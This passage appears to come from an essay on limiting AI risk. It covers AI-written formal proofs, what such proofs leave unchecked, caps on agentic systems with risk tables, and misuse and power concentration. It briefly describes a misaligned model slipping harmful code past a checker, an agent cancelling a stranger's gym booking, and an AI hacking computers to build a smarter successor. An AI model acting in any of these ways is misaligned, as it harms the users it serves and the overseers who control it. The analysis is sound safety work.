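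Claude is a general model, and it worked as an agent. Most of the best-known recent results of this kind also come from general agents. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of that theorem, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate results. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used agents based on Gemini to verify the core protections of the messaging service Signal.

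But the task itself seems to need much less than a general agent. It needs a system that reads the checker's error messages and keeps trying new proofs. A loop around a narrow proof-writing model could do that, with the sole goal of producing a proof the checker accepts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions that Harmonic, which built the specialised prover Aristotle, is verifying C programs and hardware designs. Nobody has published a comparison of specialised and general provers on the 123 libraries, so it is unknown how narrowing the prover would affect performance. A developer could also run the general agent on an isolated computer and release only the proofs that pass the checker. That limits what the agent can do in the outside world but leaves its other skills intact.

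### What the checker cannot check

A proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. A program that ignores its input and immediately exits would satisfy the no-crash property. This matters because Claude also changed some of the code. A misaligned model couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it might write a repair that never crashes and still does something harmful. People or another proof would have to rule that out.

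The proofs also depend on assumptions about the computer. OpenNET notes that they don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, by libraries that load while the program runs, or by faulty hardware. Keles adds that people must still trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and that provers can have bugs. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties have been proved.

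The Signal project had similar limits. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the project covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that experts decided what the agents should prove and had to review about 1% of the code. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove will make up more of the work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, says that specification and modelling have already become the bottleneck.

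The gym booking system that let an AI agent cancel a stranger's place shows why specification is hard. The system could have done this without crashing, so someone could have proved it crash-free without finding the flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs. They break implicit rules about how software should behave, and automated tools seldom detect them. Finding one requires knowing or guessing the rule, which for a gym means knowing something about what members expect, so a narrow prover would be at a disadvantage.

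General models can find many more kinds of flaw, but people then have to check the reports. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. In an update on the project, Anthropic said the model had found an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% of those to be real. More than 70% were still waiting for that assessment.

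In one of Yudkowsky's routes to disaster, an AI breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Verified software would make this harder. It wouldn't protect against an AI that persuades people to help it, or stop another company from training a dangerous model on its own computers.

### If four developers out of five adopt caps

Suppose five developers build general agents, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If four of the developers adopt caps that remove their risk completely, the chance falls to 5%.

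The result is very different if all the failures would share one cause. For example, a training method that everybody uses might have a hidden flaw with a 5% chance of making every uncapped system fail. The total risk is then 5% from the start and remains 5% after four developers have adopted caps. The last column below shows an intermediate case, with a 3% chance of a shared failure and enough separate risk to bring each developer's total to 5%.

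| Developers with caps | Independent causes | One shared cause | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 5% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 18.5% | 5% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 5% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 5% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A failure of alignment to generalize looks more like a cause of failure that developers would share. Soares's argument is about training itself, and the leading companies train their models in broadly similar ways. If capabilities outrun alignment at some level of ability, every developer who reaches that level with those methods faces the same problem.

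But the failures wouldn't be perfectly correlated. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the same insecure code misaligned some models and not others. Developers also differ in how carefully they test and how quickly they notice trouble. The last column is therefore more realistic than either extreme, though the shared part is probably larger than assumed here.

Partial adoption helps most when each developer's risk is small and independent of the others. If each of five uncapped developers had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, as somebody with Yudkowsky's views might think, capping four of them would reduce the total risk only from 99.999% to 90%, even if the risks were independent.

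Caps could also change how the fifth developer behaves. If customers leave the four capped companies for the one that still sells agents, it will have more money and more reason to hurry. Suppose this raises its risk from 5% to 8%. With independent causes, the caps still reduce the total risk from 23% to 8%, but with one shared cause they increase it from 5% to 8%. A developer with fewer close competitors might instead slow down. The four capped companies could also use their systems for defence, which the table doesn't include.

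### Misuse and concentration of power

A capped system can still be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, even if the cap works as intended. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, suspected Chinese state-backed attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Requiring approval for every step would have slowed the attackers down, but they would have been the ones approving the steps. A narrow system for finding software flaws would also be useful to them, since they could exploit a flaw until someone fixes it.

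Restricting access to such systems also hampers defenders. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that real-time blocking of suspicious activity "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Proofs of safety favour defenders more clearly, because an attacker gains little from learning that a library can't crash. But the tools that produce these proofs can also help with attacks. According to Schock, when DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, its system proved the copy insecure both times.

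Caps do even less to prevent concentration of power. Christiano objects to pivotal acts partly because a laboratory strong enough to restrict everybody's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. The same objection applies to capped systems. A government with sole control of a non-agentic predictor could still use it to pursue its own ambitions, for example by forecasting which officials are likely to resign and which protests are likely to spread.

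A cap on agency offers some protection against a ruler who wants to replace soldiers and civil servants with AI, because the work still needs people, and they can refuse to do it. How much protection it offers depends on how free they are to refuse. A government can pick loyal staff to approve each step. Also, if the law lets only a few supervised organisations run general systems, those organisations will have abilities that nobody else can match.
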